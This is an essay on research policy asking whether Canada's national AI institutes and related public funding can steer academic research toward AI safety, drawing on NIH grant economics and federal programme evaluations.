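# Can publicly funded national AI institutes steer research toward safety?

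## What national AI institutes are and what steering them toward safety would mean

A national AI institute is a research body with a national mandate and core public funding. Canada has three: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto, and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton. Britain has the Alan Turing Institute. Governments have funded these institutes mostly to attract researchers and promote economic growth. More recently, some governments have also wanted them to work on AI safety, meaning research and practice that keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

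Some funders use "safety" to mean preventing harms that already happen, such as fraud with a cloned voice, while others mean reducing risks from more advanced systems, such as an AI that people can no longer correct. Alignment research, which tries to make systems pursue what their developers and users intend, mostly addresses risks from advanced systems. Steering an institute toward safety, in either sense, means using money or authority to get safety work from researchers who would otherwise have done something else.

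### What an institute does and who pays

The Vector Institute publishes enough about itself to serve as an example. Its professors work for universities and also belong to the institute. Its *Annual report 2025-26* counts 57 faculty members, 1,043 graduate researchers and 451 papers in the year. The institute also gives scholarships, trains company staff, runs projects with corporate sponsors, helps start-ups and has launched a computing cluster for researchers across Canada. Its mission statement is about "innovation, growth and productivity". The report has a short passage on safety, most of it a list of nine members, out of a community of 1,488, who joined a federal safety research programme. That surely undercounts the safety work, since members can study safety with other funding, but it suggests that safety is not the institute's main focus.

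The accounts look much the same. In the year to March 2025, according to the Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials*, revenue came to C$36.9 million. The federal government supplied C$14.1 million of it, Ontario C$8.1 million and industry partners C$9.1 million. The institute spent C$12.6 million on research operations and academic partnerships, and C$15.5 million on technology adoption and what it calls business acceleration. (Universities employ the professors, so the research figure leaves out a good deal of what the research really costs.)

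Mila also gets its money from more than one source. A federal registration from July 2025, in a database kept by the Canadian newsroom IJF, lists C$21.2 million of government funding, about a third of it from Québec. The province has since added C$36 million, partly to keep its reputation as a leader in AI research, as BetaKit reported in *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila's AI research*. So a federal minister who wants more safety work from these institutes is one of several funders, and the others have their own aims.

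A university department hires professors, grants degrees and mostly lets professors choose their own topics. A national institute works with these same professors while they keep their university jobs, and gives them money, colleagues, computers and contact with firms. A company laboratory employs its researchers and can assign them to whatever the company needs. It also owns the models and the computers, which matters a great deal for safety research.

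Despite the similar name, a safety institute is a different kind of organization, a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI (some now use "security" instead of "safety" in their names). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese ones as technical government bodies with a clear mandate on advanced systems and no regulatory powers. They mainly test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for faulty safeguards. The distinction is somewhat less clear in Canada, where the AI Safety Institute sits inside a ministry but also pays academics, including members of the national institutes, to do research.

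The Canadian model dates from 2017, when the federal government announced the first national AI strategy and gave C$125 million to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to run it. CIFAR is a non-profit that had started an AI research programme in 1983, according to a federal timeline from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED, 2022). The money supported the three institutes and a set of research chairs, and a second phase from 2021 added commercialisation and technical standards (ISED, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). By the end of 2020 more than 30 other countries and regions had published strategies, according to *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Stanford HAI, 2021). Safety institutes grew out of a separate concern about the risks of advanced AI. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the most advanced models, which later became its AI Safety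 Institute. That November Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the participating governments signed a declaration about risks at the "frontier", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The United States announced a safety institute the same month, Japan set one up in February 2024, and Canada followed in November 2024.

### The means a funder has

The most direct tool is the earmarked grant, money that the recipient may spend only on a named purpose. CIFAR's Catalyst Grants are short-term, targeted grants of this kind, and CIFAR announced the first ones for AI safety in June 2025 (*The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*). An earmark can change what a laboratory studies because the laboratory can pay for its next doctoral student by taking on the safety question. But Gläser and Velarde, who study how funding shapes science, point out that the more funders tie money to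 specific content, the harder researchers may find it to keep their own programmes going. If those programmes were good, this is a loss for the funder too.

Public money can also support chosen researchers for several years and let them decide what to work on. CIFAR's *Advancing AI research in Canada* (2025) describes a Canada CIFAR AI Chair as a researcher, usually attached to one of the three institutes, who receives five years of dedicated funding. Davidson's *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (2026) reports that the government and CIFAR appointed or renewed 42 chairs in May 2026 with C$24 million, an average of about C$570,000 each. Because the funder doesn't direct the work, it can steer research toward safety only by picking people who care about safety or by giving a curious researcher time to change fields. That time matters a lot because research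 can be slow. Rupam Mahmood, a chair holder at Amii, said in CIFAR's *Strengthening Canada's AI talent ecosystem* (2025) that a *Nature* paper on how learning systems lose their ability to keep learning took four years. But a chair holder could also spend all five years on robotics, and that would count as a success under the programme.

A government can also try to change the institute itself, by rewriting its mandate or pressing for a director who puts safety first. This affects which hires, partnerships and programmes the institute favours. It costs little money but is probably less effective than it looks, because professors with university posts can ignore much of what an institute's leadership wants.

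Many AI experiments need more computing power than a university can afford, so whoever allocates it has some say over which experiments happen. A funder could reserve a share for safety work. In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, the Canadian government promised a public supercomputer for researchers and smaller firms. Without a reserved share, the machine would help safety research only as much as it helps other work.

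Finally, the state can do the research itself. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes the institute's two research streams. In one, CIFAR funds researchers who propose their own safety questions. In the other, the National Research Council, a federal research agency, carries out projects directed by the government, such as work on cybersecurity or with other countries' safety institutes. When research is done inside government, officials can steer it directly by choosing the questions, though those choices can change after the next election.

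### Three tests of steering

The first question is whether the funding changed what researchers study. A rise in the number of safety papers would not show this, because interest in AI safety has also grown in places with no such programme. A fair test would compare what researchers studied before and after they were funded with what similar unfunded researchers studied over the same period. Few people have run such a test in any field of science. *Governing Science*, a 2016 literature review by Gläser and Laudel, found that little was known about how governance affects the content of research.

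An institute passes the talent test if it attracts or keeps people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. The pull from companies was strong well before the present boom. Stanford HAI reported that about 65% of new North American AI PhDs went into industry in 2019, up from 44.4% in 2010. The Vector Institute reports that 91% of employed graduates from its recognised master's programmes remained in Ontario, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have stayed anyway. A programme could also pass the talent test without doing anything for safety, for example by keeping ten robotics professors in the country.

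The remaining test is whether safety gained priority relative to the funder's other aims. Budgets give a rough answer. In its June 2026 strategy, the Canadian government pledged C$50 million for its safety institute and C$130 million for commercialising AI research, as McLauchlan reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026). But budgets can mislead, because safety funding can grow every year and still shrink as a share of the total. Better evidence comes from cases where the aims conflict, such as when a budget is cut, only one post is open, or a sponsor would prefer not to have a result published.

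### Additionality and relabelling

All three tests require comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the money had not been spent. Economists call the difference additionality. HCA's *Additionality Guide* (2014), a handbook from England's housing and regeneration agency, quotes British Treasury guidance that counts an impact as additional if it would not have occurred without the intervention.

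Suppose a government funds ten safety projects at C$1 million each. If six of them would have run anyway on other grants, the government has added only four projects, at a cost of C$2.5 million each, though it can truthfully announce ten. If one of those four hired its only postdoctoral researcher away from another safety project, which then closed, the net gain is three projects.

The six projects may still be worthwhile. Slides from fteval, an Austrian platform for research policy evaluation, distinguish three kinds of additionality. Input additionality is the extra money, staff or equipment that went in because of the programme. Output additionality is the results that nobody would have produced otherwise. Behavioural additionality is a lasting change in how the recipient works. Both the slides and the OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* deal with firms, and the OECD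 advises evaluators to look at the conduct and direction of research as well as the amount. The same idea applies to professors. If the grant keeps one of the six project leaders in safety for the next decade, the programme will have achieved something that a count of projects doesn't measure.

In practice, nobody can see which six, because the funder receives ten final reports that all describe work that happened. The funder can compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out or with researchers in a similar country, or it can ask the winners whether the grant was decisive. Asking the winners is cheapest, but they have an obvious reason to say yes.

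Relabelling makes all this worse. A researcher who has spent years making image-recognition systems cope with blurred or damaged pictures might respond to a new safety grant by putting "safety" in the title of the next proposal and continuing the same work. The count of safety projects would then rise without any change in the research agenda. The new label need not be dishonest, since many definitions of safety include reliability under unusual conditions.

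Whole organisations can also relabel existing work as safety work, or at least leave outsiders unsure whether they have. Singapore's government gave an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, the role of a safety institute, and Araujo and colleagues could not tell from public information whether it had really become one. They had similar doubts about the Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of Chinese organisations, because its members might have done the projects on its website anyway. Broad definitions of safety make relabelling easier. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's remit covers impersonation and fraud as well as systems that may hinder human oversight, which is defensible but would include a great many existing projects.

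### Why steering might work, and why it might not

The best argument for public steering is that companies building frontier AI have a stake in the results of their own safety research, and that the market will tend to supply too little of it. A publicly funded researcher can report that a product's safeguards fail without endangering an employer's sales. Much of the knowledge is also a public good in the economist's sense. A reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, for example, would help every developer and every user, most of whom would never pay the people who found it. The national institutes already have researchers who could do this work. In the Government of Canada's announcement of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, welcomed the new institute and argued that frontier AI is developing so fast that substantial investment in safety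 research is essential.

The institutes are only partly independent of industry. Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA are among the Vector Institute's top-tier sponsors. Some analysts cited by Araujo and colleagues worry that even government safety institutes are close enough to industry to lose some impartiality.

Sceptics can point first to small budgets. The Canadian AI Safety Institute started with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, and its American counterpart had US$10 million for 2024/25. These budgets have to pay for researchers whom companies also want to hire. In the Canadian government's 2026 strategy, ISED acknowledges that rival economies offer higher compensation, advanced computing and deeper pools of capital. Public funding also depends on political cycles. CIFAR and the three institutes asked for another C$186 million to extend the chairs to 2036, and The Logic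 reported that the government did not immediately agree.

Access may be a harder problem than pay. The leading companies hold the frontier models and decide who may look inside them. Academics can study smaller models or ones whose developers have released them, but the findings may not carry over to frontier models. How much this limits researchers depends on the kind of safety research. A mathematical result about training methods needs no access, and a good deal of work on how to design tests can start on a small model. But researchers need access to the newest system to find out whether it would help someone build a weapon.

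## What it costs to change what scientists study

Even a researcher with full access to every frontier model would have to drop other work to study their safety, and people who have spent ten years on a subject are reluctant to leave it. Economists have measured how much money it takes to change what scientists study most carefully in American health research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical science, records who applied for which money, so economists can see which offers scientists ignored as well as which they took up. No comparable estimate seems to exist for AI, so the health figures have to serve as a starting point.

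### Calls with a topic attached

Most NIH research grants come from open competitions, in which scientists can propose almost any topic within the agency's health mission. The agency also issues targeted calls, or "requests for applications", each with money set aside for a single competition on a stated topic. Scientists can ignore a call and still enter the open competitions. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the Harvard economist Kyle Myers (2020) used scientists' choices about whether to apply to these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to work on something slightly different.

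NIH staff told Myers where the topics come from, and he describes their answers in the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*. Congress asks for work on particular diseases, often after lobbying by patient groups, and the staff look for gaps where the agency has no active grants. What Congress wants tends to reach scientists in diluted form. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, legislators requested research on the virus, and the agency did ask for a Zika vaccine, but as one item in a broader call covering many bacteria and viruses. A scientist could answer that call without going near Zika. (A ministry that issues a call on "AI safety" in general should expect something similar.)

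Myers then measured how far each call was from each scientist's past work. He compared the text of the call with the abstracts of the scientist's publications, using an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. Two texts score as similar when they both make heavy use of terms that are rare elsewhere, so sharing the name of an obscure virus raises the score much more than sharing the word "patients".

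The appendix illustrates the units with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial, and an average one for NIH applicants would be a trial of a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, both in rhesus monkeys. The gap between those two projects is one standard deviation of similarity, though to an outsider they look like nearly the same job.

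### The price of a small move

Myers paired roughly 140,000 scientists with the calls they could have entered, which gave about 20 million pairs, and modelled the probability that the scientist in each pair applied:

Pr(apply) = α + σS + φP + δN + error

S is the similarity between the scientist's past work and the call, P is the purse (all the money set aside for the call), and N is the number of rivals the scientist expects. The coefficients σ, φ and δ are the weights on S, P and N, and α is a baseline.

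A larger purse attracts more applicants, and the added competition makes applying less attractive. Nobody can observe how many rivals scientists expected, so Myers first predicts each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and purse alone, adds up the predictions for each call, and uses the total as N. In one version of the estimate, the coefficient on money is 2.38 without this correction and 4.11 with it, so omitting it would make scientists seem to care much less about money than they do.

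Now suppose the agency moves a call further from a scientist's past work, so that similarity falls by ΔS. To keep that scientist equally likely to apply, with the same expected competition, it has to enlarge the purse by:

ΔP = (σ / φ) × ΔS

In the same version of the estimate, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity adds 17.5 applicants per 10,000 scientists, and an increase of one standard deviation in the purse adds 4.11. The average is about 5.5 applicants per 10,000. Making up for a drop of one standard deviation in similarity therefore takes about 4.3 standard deviations of extra purse (17.5 divided by 4.11). In the three other versions in the appendix that use the same units and also allow for rivals, the figure ranges from 3.2 to 5.6.

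The abstract of Myers's working paper, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the result in dollars. A move of one standard deviation requires a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies that a scientist who starts with about $333,000 a year would need about $1.33 million. These are expected amounts, so they already allow for the chance of losing the competition.

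In lecture slides, Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, puts the elasticity itself at about 0.1. The elasticity is the percentage change in similarity that a 1% change in expected funding can buy:

ε = (φ / σ) × (P / S) ≈ 0.1

At that rate, increasing funding by 300%, from $333,000 to $1.33 million, would get a scientist to take on a project about 30% less similar to their earlier work.

The $1 million figure is the price of moving a given scientist, so multiplying it by the number of safety researchers a government wants would overstate the cost. A funder can instead look for people whose work is already close to what it wants, and NIH calls mostly seem to work this way. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call has roughly 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applies as being at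 the 80th percentile. The agency also pays far less than a fourfold premium, presumably because winners of targeted grants were already doing similar work. By the appendix's figures, first-year awards from targeted calls are about 9% larger than open awards in the same research area, and about 22% larger than open awards to the same scientist.

The model can't fully separate the effect of distance from that of dislike. If the staff aim their calls at neglected subjects, some scientists may stay away because they think the subject is a dead end, and more money would be a poor remedy for that. Lobbying could instead push the calls toward diseases where the science is already promising. Myers discusses both possibilities, and his tests found no sign that the calls were aimed at fashionable topics.

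Targeted funding also doesn't seem to produce worse science. In the appendix comparison with the most controls, winning either a targeted or an open grant raises the journal-impact measure of a scientist's later papers by 7%. The published article also suggests that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

### Who moves, and who changes the wording

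Myers's main estimate is about who applies, not whether the money then changes the research. The best evidence on that second question from this decade is rather awkward for funders. In their draft paper *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) followed the applicants to 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They matched these applicants with similar scientists who could have applied but didn't, and measured how close everyone's papers were to the text of the call, before and after. Applicants moved toward the topic more than non-applicants did, but the winners did not move detectably faster than the unsuccessful applicants.

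Mancuso and Broström had expected some of this. Writing a proposal makes people read a new literature, find collaborators and think up projects, and a rejected applicant may carry on with other money. If that explains the result, a call for proposals is good value, because it also shifts the work of applicants it doesn't fund. But scientists may instead apply when they are already turning toward a subject, in which case the call may have changed very little. Matching people on their past papers can't rule that out, because those papers don't show what they planned to study next.

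The result also undermines one of the more sensible ways to estimate additionality, which is to compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. In Sweden, that comparison would show no effect on topics even if the call had redirected both groups. A funder would also need data on non-applicants.

It is also unclear how long winners stay on the new topic. Myers says in his slides, without qualification, that redirections persist. Mancuso and Broström cite the same study as finding that winners' papers resemble the call at first but become less similar to it after a few years. Both could be right if the typical winner returns only partway to their earlier research.

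All of these studies measure topics through the words scientists choose, so relabelled work would look a bit like a change of subject. Interviews can help with this problem. The sociologist Grit Laudel interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities for *The art of getting funded* (2006). Shrinking university budgets had made them dependent on outside grants. The physicists chose their funders strategically and adapted their research to suit them, and the adaptation affected how good and how innovative the research was. Leading scientists used different strategies from everyone else, so an average effect may not apply to them, though they are usually the people a funder most wants to redirect.

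Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, sorts these responses into four groups: changing the funding environment, finding ways to acquire money, finding ways to use it, and adapting the content of the research. When a call for safety research comes out, a professor who works on uncertainty estimates for medical scans might lobby for a definition of safety that includes medical scans. She might describe her current project in the call's language, or win the grant and spend part of it on a student who does something else. Or she might start work on a new question, as the funder intended. Laudel argues that all four responses have repercussions for content, so the first three aren't simply evasion.

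Most professors also hold several grants at once. Laudel, Thomas and Ramos-Vielba (2022), in *Hunting or gathering; feasting or starving?*, criticise earlier research for concentrating on single grants and neglecting the wider range of funding that researchers seek. The effect of a small safety grant may depend less on its own terms than on what the professor's other funders will tolerate. Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, cites evidence that when funders all award grants by competition, researchers fit their agendas to the funders' programmes and avoid risky projects.

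### Funding people for longer

A funder can also pick good scientists and let them choose their topics. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, appoints life scientists as investigators for renewable terms of several years, allows them to change direction without asking, and tolerates early failure. Ordinary NIH grants pay for a defined project, and a laboratory whose project disappoints can easily lose its funding at the next renewal.

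Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared scientists under the two systems. Because the institute picks people who are already doing very well, they built a control group from NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's record up to that point to estimate the probability of becoming a Hughes investigator, and gave more weight to the control scientists who looked most like appointees. Then they compared how each group's output changed over time, which removes any fixed difference in talent. The investigators in the study joined the institute between 1993 and 1995, according to an account in Slate.

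The appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by about 39% and the number in the top 1% by citations by about 96%. The investigators' papers also used newer keywords and overlapped less with their own earlier work, as one would expect from people exploring. They published about 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. I would expect more flops from a scheme that encouraged risk and fewer from one that merely picked winners, so the increase makes the rest of the result more believable.

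The comparison may still be biased, because the weighting uses only scientists' records and a selection committee may have spotted promise that the records don't show. The appointment also combined freedom with generous funding and considerable prestige, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the long horizon alone.

For steering, though, it matters more that the Hughes investigators chose their own new directions. Their appointments got them to take longer steps, but only Myers's calls pull people toward a topic the funder has chosen, at a high price per step.

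### What carries over to AI

Part of the cost of switching topics in biomedicine is equipment. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, and a machine for one kind of experiment may be useless for the next. In AI, the same processors can train an image classifier and test a language model for misleading answers, and much of the software carries over too. For someone who already works on language models, moving into alignment is probably cheaper than Myers's figures suggest. A roboticist would have much more to learn, and how much a mathematician would have to learn would depend heavily on the problem.

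But the new project may need far more computing than the old one, and paying for it can use up a cash grant. Laudel thought her findings would extend to other resource-intensive fields, and much modern AI research is resource-intensive because of the computing it needs. When computing is scarce, time on a public machine that the funder reserves for safety work could do more to get researchers to switch topics than the equivalent cash would, since they can't easily get that time elsewhere.

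Company salaries are a bigger difference between AI and the NIH setting. In Myers's model, a scientist who ignores a call enters the open competition or doesn't apply, and the value of those alternatives stays fixed. An AI researcher may instead leave for a company. A grant that makes safety a slightly better topic for a professor does little to keep her at the university, and the students who would do most of the work are thinking about their next job. Demand from companies could help or hurt safety research. If companies want to hire people with safety experience, students will choose the subject without any public money, and a funder will find it hard to show that its grants made the difference.

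Topics in AI also change quickly. Researchers who are used to switching topics every couple of years should need less persuading to switch again, but they may leave the new topic just as readily. A funder that takes a year to write a call, review the proposals and sign the contracts may end up funding work on a question that is already out of date.

### Small grants and long chairs

A one-year safety grant of C$100,000, for example, is a small fraction of Myers's extra $1 million a year, and a professor who changed subject for it would have to find new money within months. So most applicants should be people already working on safety or something near it. The grant could be useful to them, since it might pay for a student or experiments they couldn't otherwise fund. Some of the other applicants will relabel their existing work as safety. A narrow call for proposals, such as one on detecting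 deception in language models, would make relabelling harder but attract fewer applicants.

The Swedish results suggest one way small grants could do better than this. If writing the proposal is what leads researchers to change topics, a modest call with many applicants might shift more research than a generous one with few. CIFAR could check this for its own safety grants by comparing what rejected applicants and similar researchers who never applied publish two or three years later.

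The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs look more like the Hughes appointments, though they provide less money, averaging about C$114,000 a year for the May 2026 chairs. If the American results hold at that level of funding, chair holders should try more new subjects, write more highly cited papers, and fail somewhat more often. Whether the new subjects include safety would still depend on whom the selection committee picks. If it selects on citations alone, it should expect better-cited work on whatever interests the chair holders, which for most of them probably won't be safety.

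## What evaluations of Canada's AI strategy measured and found

CIFAR named its first 29 AI chairs in 2018, so Canada has had years to see what researchers do with flexible funding. ISED, the federal innovation ministry, has published programme evaluations of the first and second phases of the strategy, which together are the most detailed public account of its results. They contain many figures on students, partnerships and company projects, but little more than a few words in brackets on whether anyone's research moved toward safety.

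### From the budget to the laboratory

The first phase cost C$125 million over 2017–22, and ISED's evaluation of CIFAR (2022) traced where the money went. The ministry paid CIFAR under a contribution agreement, which limits what the recipient can spend the money on and requires it to report back. CIFAR passed 93% on to the three institutes and kept 7% for administration, coordination and a small programme on AI and society. The chairs were the largest item, at C$86.5 million. The institutes nominated candidates and CIFAR approved them. At the one institute whose chair spending the evaluators reviewed, 42% of the money went to paying and training graduate students, and 40% went to topping up the chair holders' own salaries.

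Ministers chose CIFAR, and CIFAR chose chair holders from the nominees, but no one in this process chose a research question before the chair holders did.

In its 2021 budget, the government promised C$443.8 million over ten years for a second phase, which the minister launched in June 2022 (ISED, 2024). The split below comes from the 2022 evaluation and ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025).

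| Recipient | C$ million | Years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | 208 | 2021–31 | AI chairs, training and research (160); CIFAR's other research programmes (48) |
| Global Innovation Clusters | 125 | 2021–26 | Company projects that develop or adopt AI |
| Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute | 60 | 2021–26 | Helping organisations use AI and turn research into products |
| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | 40 | 2021–26 | Computing for AI researchers |
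| Standards Council of Canada | 8.6 | 2021–26 | AI standards |

(The rows come to C$2.2 million less than the total. The budget gave CIFAR's AI work C$162.2 million, and ISED's later figure is C$160 million.)

Of the C$208 million, C$48 million supports CIFAR's older programmes on subjects outside AI, such as quantum materials and child development. The rest, about 36% of the second phase's funding, is for AI researchers and their students, while 42% is for commercialisation through the clusters and the institutes.

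The C$60 million for the institutes is the funding most relevant to steering them, because ISED paid it directly and tied it to a purpose. That purpose was mainly to help Canadian businesses develop and use AI, with a phrase about encouraging responsible use. The government therefore used its 2021 earmark to bring the national institutes closer to companies.

### What grew in the first phase

The 2022 evaluation covers all of CIFAR from April 2016 to March 2021, including its work on yeast genetics and cosmology as well as the AI strategy. The evaluators collected 219 survey responses (a 30% response rate), held 31 interviews and wrote five case studies, including one on each national institute.

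Almost everything counted in the evaluations had grown. By March 2021 there were 105 chairs, against a target of 85. Members of the institutes supervised 1,431 students and postdoctoral researchers, up from 504 three years earlier. The chairs published 880 peer-reviewed papers a year, up from 332. Papers institute researchers co-wrote with people from companies rose from 16 a year to 276, which is the closest these figures come to showing a change in the kind of research.

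ISED reports that nearly a quarter of CIFAR's community turned their research to COVID-19 during the pandemic. CIFAR also opened a call for small grants on AI and the disease. Interviewees partly credited the flexible funding for the shift. This is decent evidence that such funding doesn't hinder researchers who already want to change topics. It is weaker evidence that the funding caused the change, since scientists around the world, on many kinds of grants, also turned to COVID-19 in 2020.

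The evaluators asked members of CIFAR's older programmes what would have happened to their research without CIFAR's money. Of the 160 who answered, 38 (24%) said the research would not have occurred, and 100 said it might have gone ahead but would have suffered in scope, quality or timing. ISED gave no comparable figure for the AI chairs, but it found that 43 of 51 respondents from the AI strategy also had grants from the federal research councils.

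The first phase also had an aim fairly close to safety, in the sense of addressing present harms. CIFAR's AI & Society programme held 22 events on subjects such as inequality and medical ethics, which ISED expected to produce "new insights about implications of AI". The measure of this was rather weak, since organisers only asked participants whether they had encountered new ideas. Between 84% and 89% said yes.

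ISED's evaluators warned that many interviewees ran the programme or were funded by it, and might have described it too favourably. They also found double-counted papers and some implausibly high numbers in the data CIFAR's researchers reported about themselves, and recommended better checks.

### A report dated too early

The second evaluation has "January 2025" on its title page, but it must have appeared later because it covers the period to 31 March 2025 and includes figures for the whole 2024–25 financial year. In a June 2025 planning document, the ministry (ISED, 2025) still listed it as unfinished work carried over from the year before. In its index of evaluations, the ministry lists it under 2025–26, a year that ended in March 2026. The evaluation therefore came out after June 2025 and probably before April 2026. The date may be a mistake for January 2026, but that is a guess.

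The date matters a little because a reader who trusted it might excuse the evaluators for overlooking recent events. They finished at least seven months after the Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, but their appendix on other federal AI programmes omits it. The appendix lists around a dozen schemes, from regional business grants to a supercomputer.

The evaluators used a similar mix of methods to their predecessors. They interviewed 38 people: six ministry managers, 14 executives and board members of the organisations that deliver the programme, 15 chair holders and scientific advisers, and three members of a CIFAR committee. They also wrote four case studies, choosing the projects in consultation with people involved in the strategy. One of their five surveys bears on research agendas. It went to 120 chair holders, and 72 replied. The other four went to companies that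 had received money or help, and had response rates from 20% to 56%. The Vector Institute surveyed its own partners.

### What the chairs said about their research

Of the responding chairs, 42% said their research would not have occurred without CIFAR's money, and about half said its scope, quality or timing would have been different. And 65% said taking part in CIFAR's networks and programmes had influenced the direction of their research.

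The 65% is the only figure in either evaluation that directly addresses AI researchers' agendas, but it is vague because ISED doesn't report which way the influence ran. It would include both a chair holder who took up medical imaging after meeting a hospital researcher and one who took up alignment after a talk at Mila. The answers about what chairs valued most are somewhat more helpful. The freedom to recruit researchers and students came first (85%), followed by contact with the institutes (79%) and with other chairs (77%). If colleagues have that much effect, a funder could influence agendas by choosing who works in the same building, though it would have to accept whatever interests those researchers.

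Interviewees also told the evaluators that five years of stable, flexible funding let researchers explore new topics and pivot quickly. ISED mentions AI safety in brackets as an example of a pivot, but gives no names or numbers and doesn't describe the researchers' earlier work. The ministry's glossary defines AI safety broadly, as practices and principles that ensure AI benefits humanity and "minimizes potential harm". This covers present harms, risks from advanced systems and most well-meant applied work. A pivot to safety could therefore mean moving from game-playing programs to the control of advanced AI, or adding one extra fairness check to a hospital model.

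One of ISED's 12 formal findings is that the second phase advanced AI ethics and safety. The support for the safety part is thin. Interviewees and survey respondents held that view, and ISED says that programme data and client surveys support their views in general. But the contributions it lists from those data are patents and other intellectual property, AI skills, new products, efficiency, and jobs and growth, none of which is about safety. When company partners said which of their AI abilities had improved through working with the institutes, 64% named building models and 22% named ethics and governance, the lowest share of the five options.

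CIFAR's publicity has a similar mismatch between label and content. The impact report *AICan* (2023) profiles three chairs under the heading "Responsible AI". Foutse Khomh at Mila studies how to make AI systems trustworthy, and Sheila McIlraith at the Vector Institute works on safe AI and on ethics teaching for computer science students. The third, Alona Fyshe at Amii, scans infants' brains to map how language develops, in the hope of understanding AI language models better. Her work may well be excellent science, but it is hard to see what research a heading that includes it would exclude. The report's testimonials are mostly about scale. Martha White, a chair holder at Amii, already wanted to bring reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) into real-world use, and the chair paid for more people to work on it. She explains: "I need a larger team, and CIFAR funding helps me build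 that."

A case study of CIFAR's Catalyst Grants gives better evidence of changed behaviour. Applicants had to collaborate with a chair and with another institution. One recipient worked with four researchers at universities in Canada and the United States, none of whom they had worked with before. Rules about partners can apparently bring together people who would otherwise not have met. The projects had little in common, since one included tools for auditing AI systems and the other was a search for gravitational waves.

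### Societal projects, late computers and unfunded diplomacy

According to ISED, the institutes ran between 14 and 25 collaborative projects a year on the societal implications of AI, against a target of two. This count was the nearest thing the second phase had to a safety measure, but a study of how chatbots mislead voters and a workshop on AI in farming would each count as one project. The target was also probably too low, since the institutes beat it at least sevenfold, and several other targets in the programme were undemanding too. In 2021–22, the first year of the phase, the institutes already had 314 active partnerships, against a target of 250 for March 2026, and 175 research teams, against a target of 150. Because they started above these targets, meeting them doesn't show what the new money added.

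The strategy's computing project went badly, with most steps running one to two years late. ISED gave the Digital Research Alliance, a non-profit that runs shared research computers, C$40 million for computers dedicated to AI research. The Alliance planned to select its systems in spring 2023 but did so about 21 months late. It budgeted roughly C$619,000 for the first year and spent none of it. Equipment was scarce, and many organisations had a say in buying it. Agreeing on how to share the processors added to the delay, because the institutes wanted quick access while the national bodies wanted a fair process for everyone. By the time of the evaluation, large language models had pushed demand far beyond what the project could supply, and people involved called it a stopgap. The government has since put C$2 billion into a larger computing plan.

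A chair holder who wanted to start testing language models in 2023, perhaps for safety, could not count on the strategy's computers. The delay also suggests that steering research by reserving computer time for safety work is harder than it looks on paper. Agreeing on who would get what was already one cause of the delay, and reserving a share for one subject would have given the parties something else to argue about.

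The third problem was diplomacy on responsible AI, which had quickly grown to include summits, joint reports and foreign partners that nobody had planned for in 2021. CIFAR staff and others told the evaluators that this work had become essential but that the second phase didn't properly fund it, so CIFAR and its partner institutions paid for some of it out of their own budgets. In response, one of the evaluation's three recommendations was that the ministry's branch in charge of the programme should "explore approaches" to giving CIFAR specific support for international partnerships in areas such as responsible AI. The other two recommendations concern coordination among the programme's many parts and lessons from the computing delays.

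That request is modest and concerns meetings and partnerships more than research, but it is the evaluators' only proposal for new funding for anything close to safety.

### An outcome nobody wrote down

Before a Canadian programme gets an evaluation, it has a logic model, a chart of the results that the spending is supposed to produce. For the second phase, ISED lists these:

- in the short run, more engagement with companies on commercialising AI, more investment in such projects, more support for interdisciplinary research and training, and more collaboration between AI researchers and other organisations
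- in the medium run, companies that are better able to use AI, wider sharing of AI knowledge, and more highly qualified people
- in the long run, economic and social benefits, and a research base that keeps its international standing

The evaluators wrote one question for each outcome, plus one about need and one about efficiency. Safety was not among the outcomes, so no question covered it, and the evaluators could not have concluded that the strategy succeeded or failed on safety. If every chair in the country had moved into alignment research, the evaluation would still have recorded papers, students and collaborations, much as it did.

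The ministry tracked "social benefits", which could arguably include safety, mostly with international rankings, jobs and company results. A country can do well on all of those while its researchers ignore safety. The first phase was slightly better because its logic model listed a clearer public understanding of AI's implications as an expected outcome. In the second phase, this remained only as a target of two projects a year.

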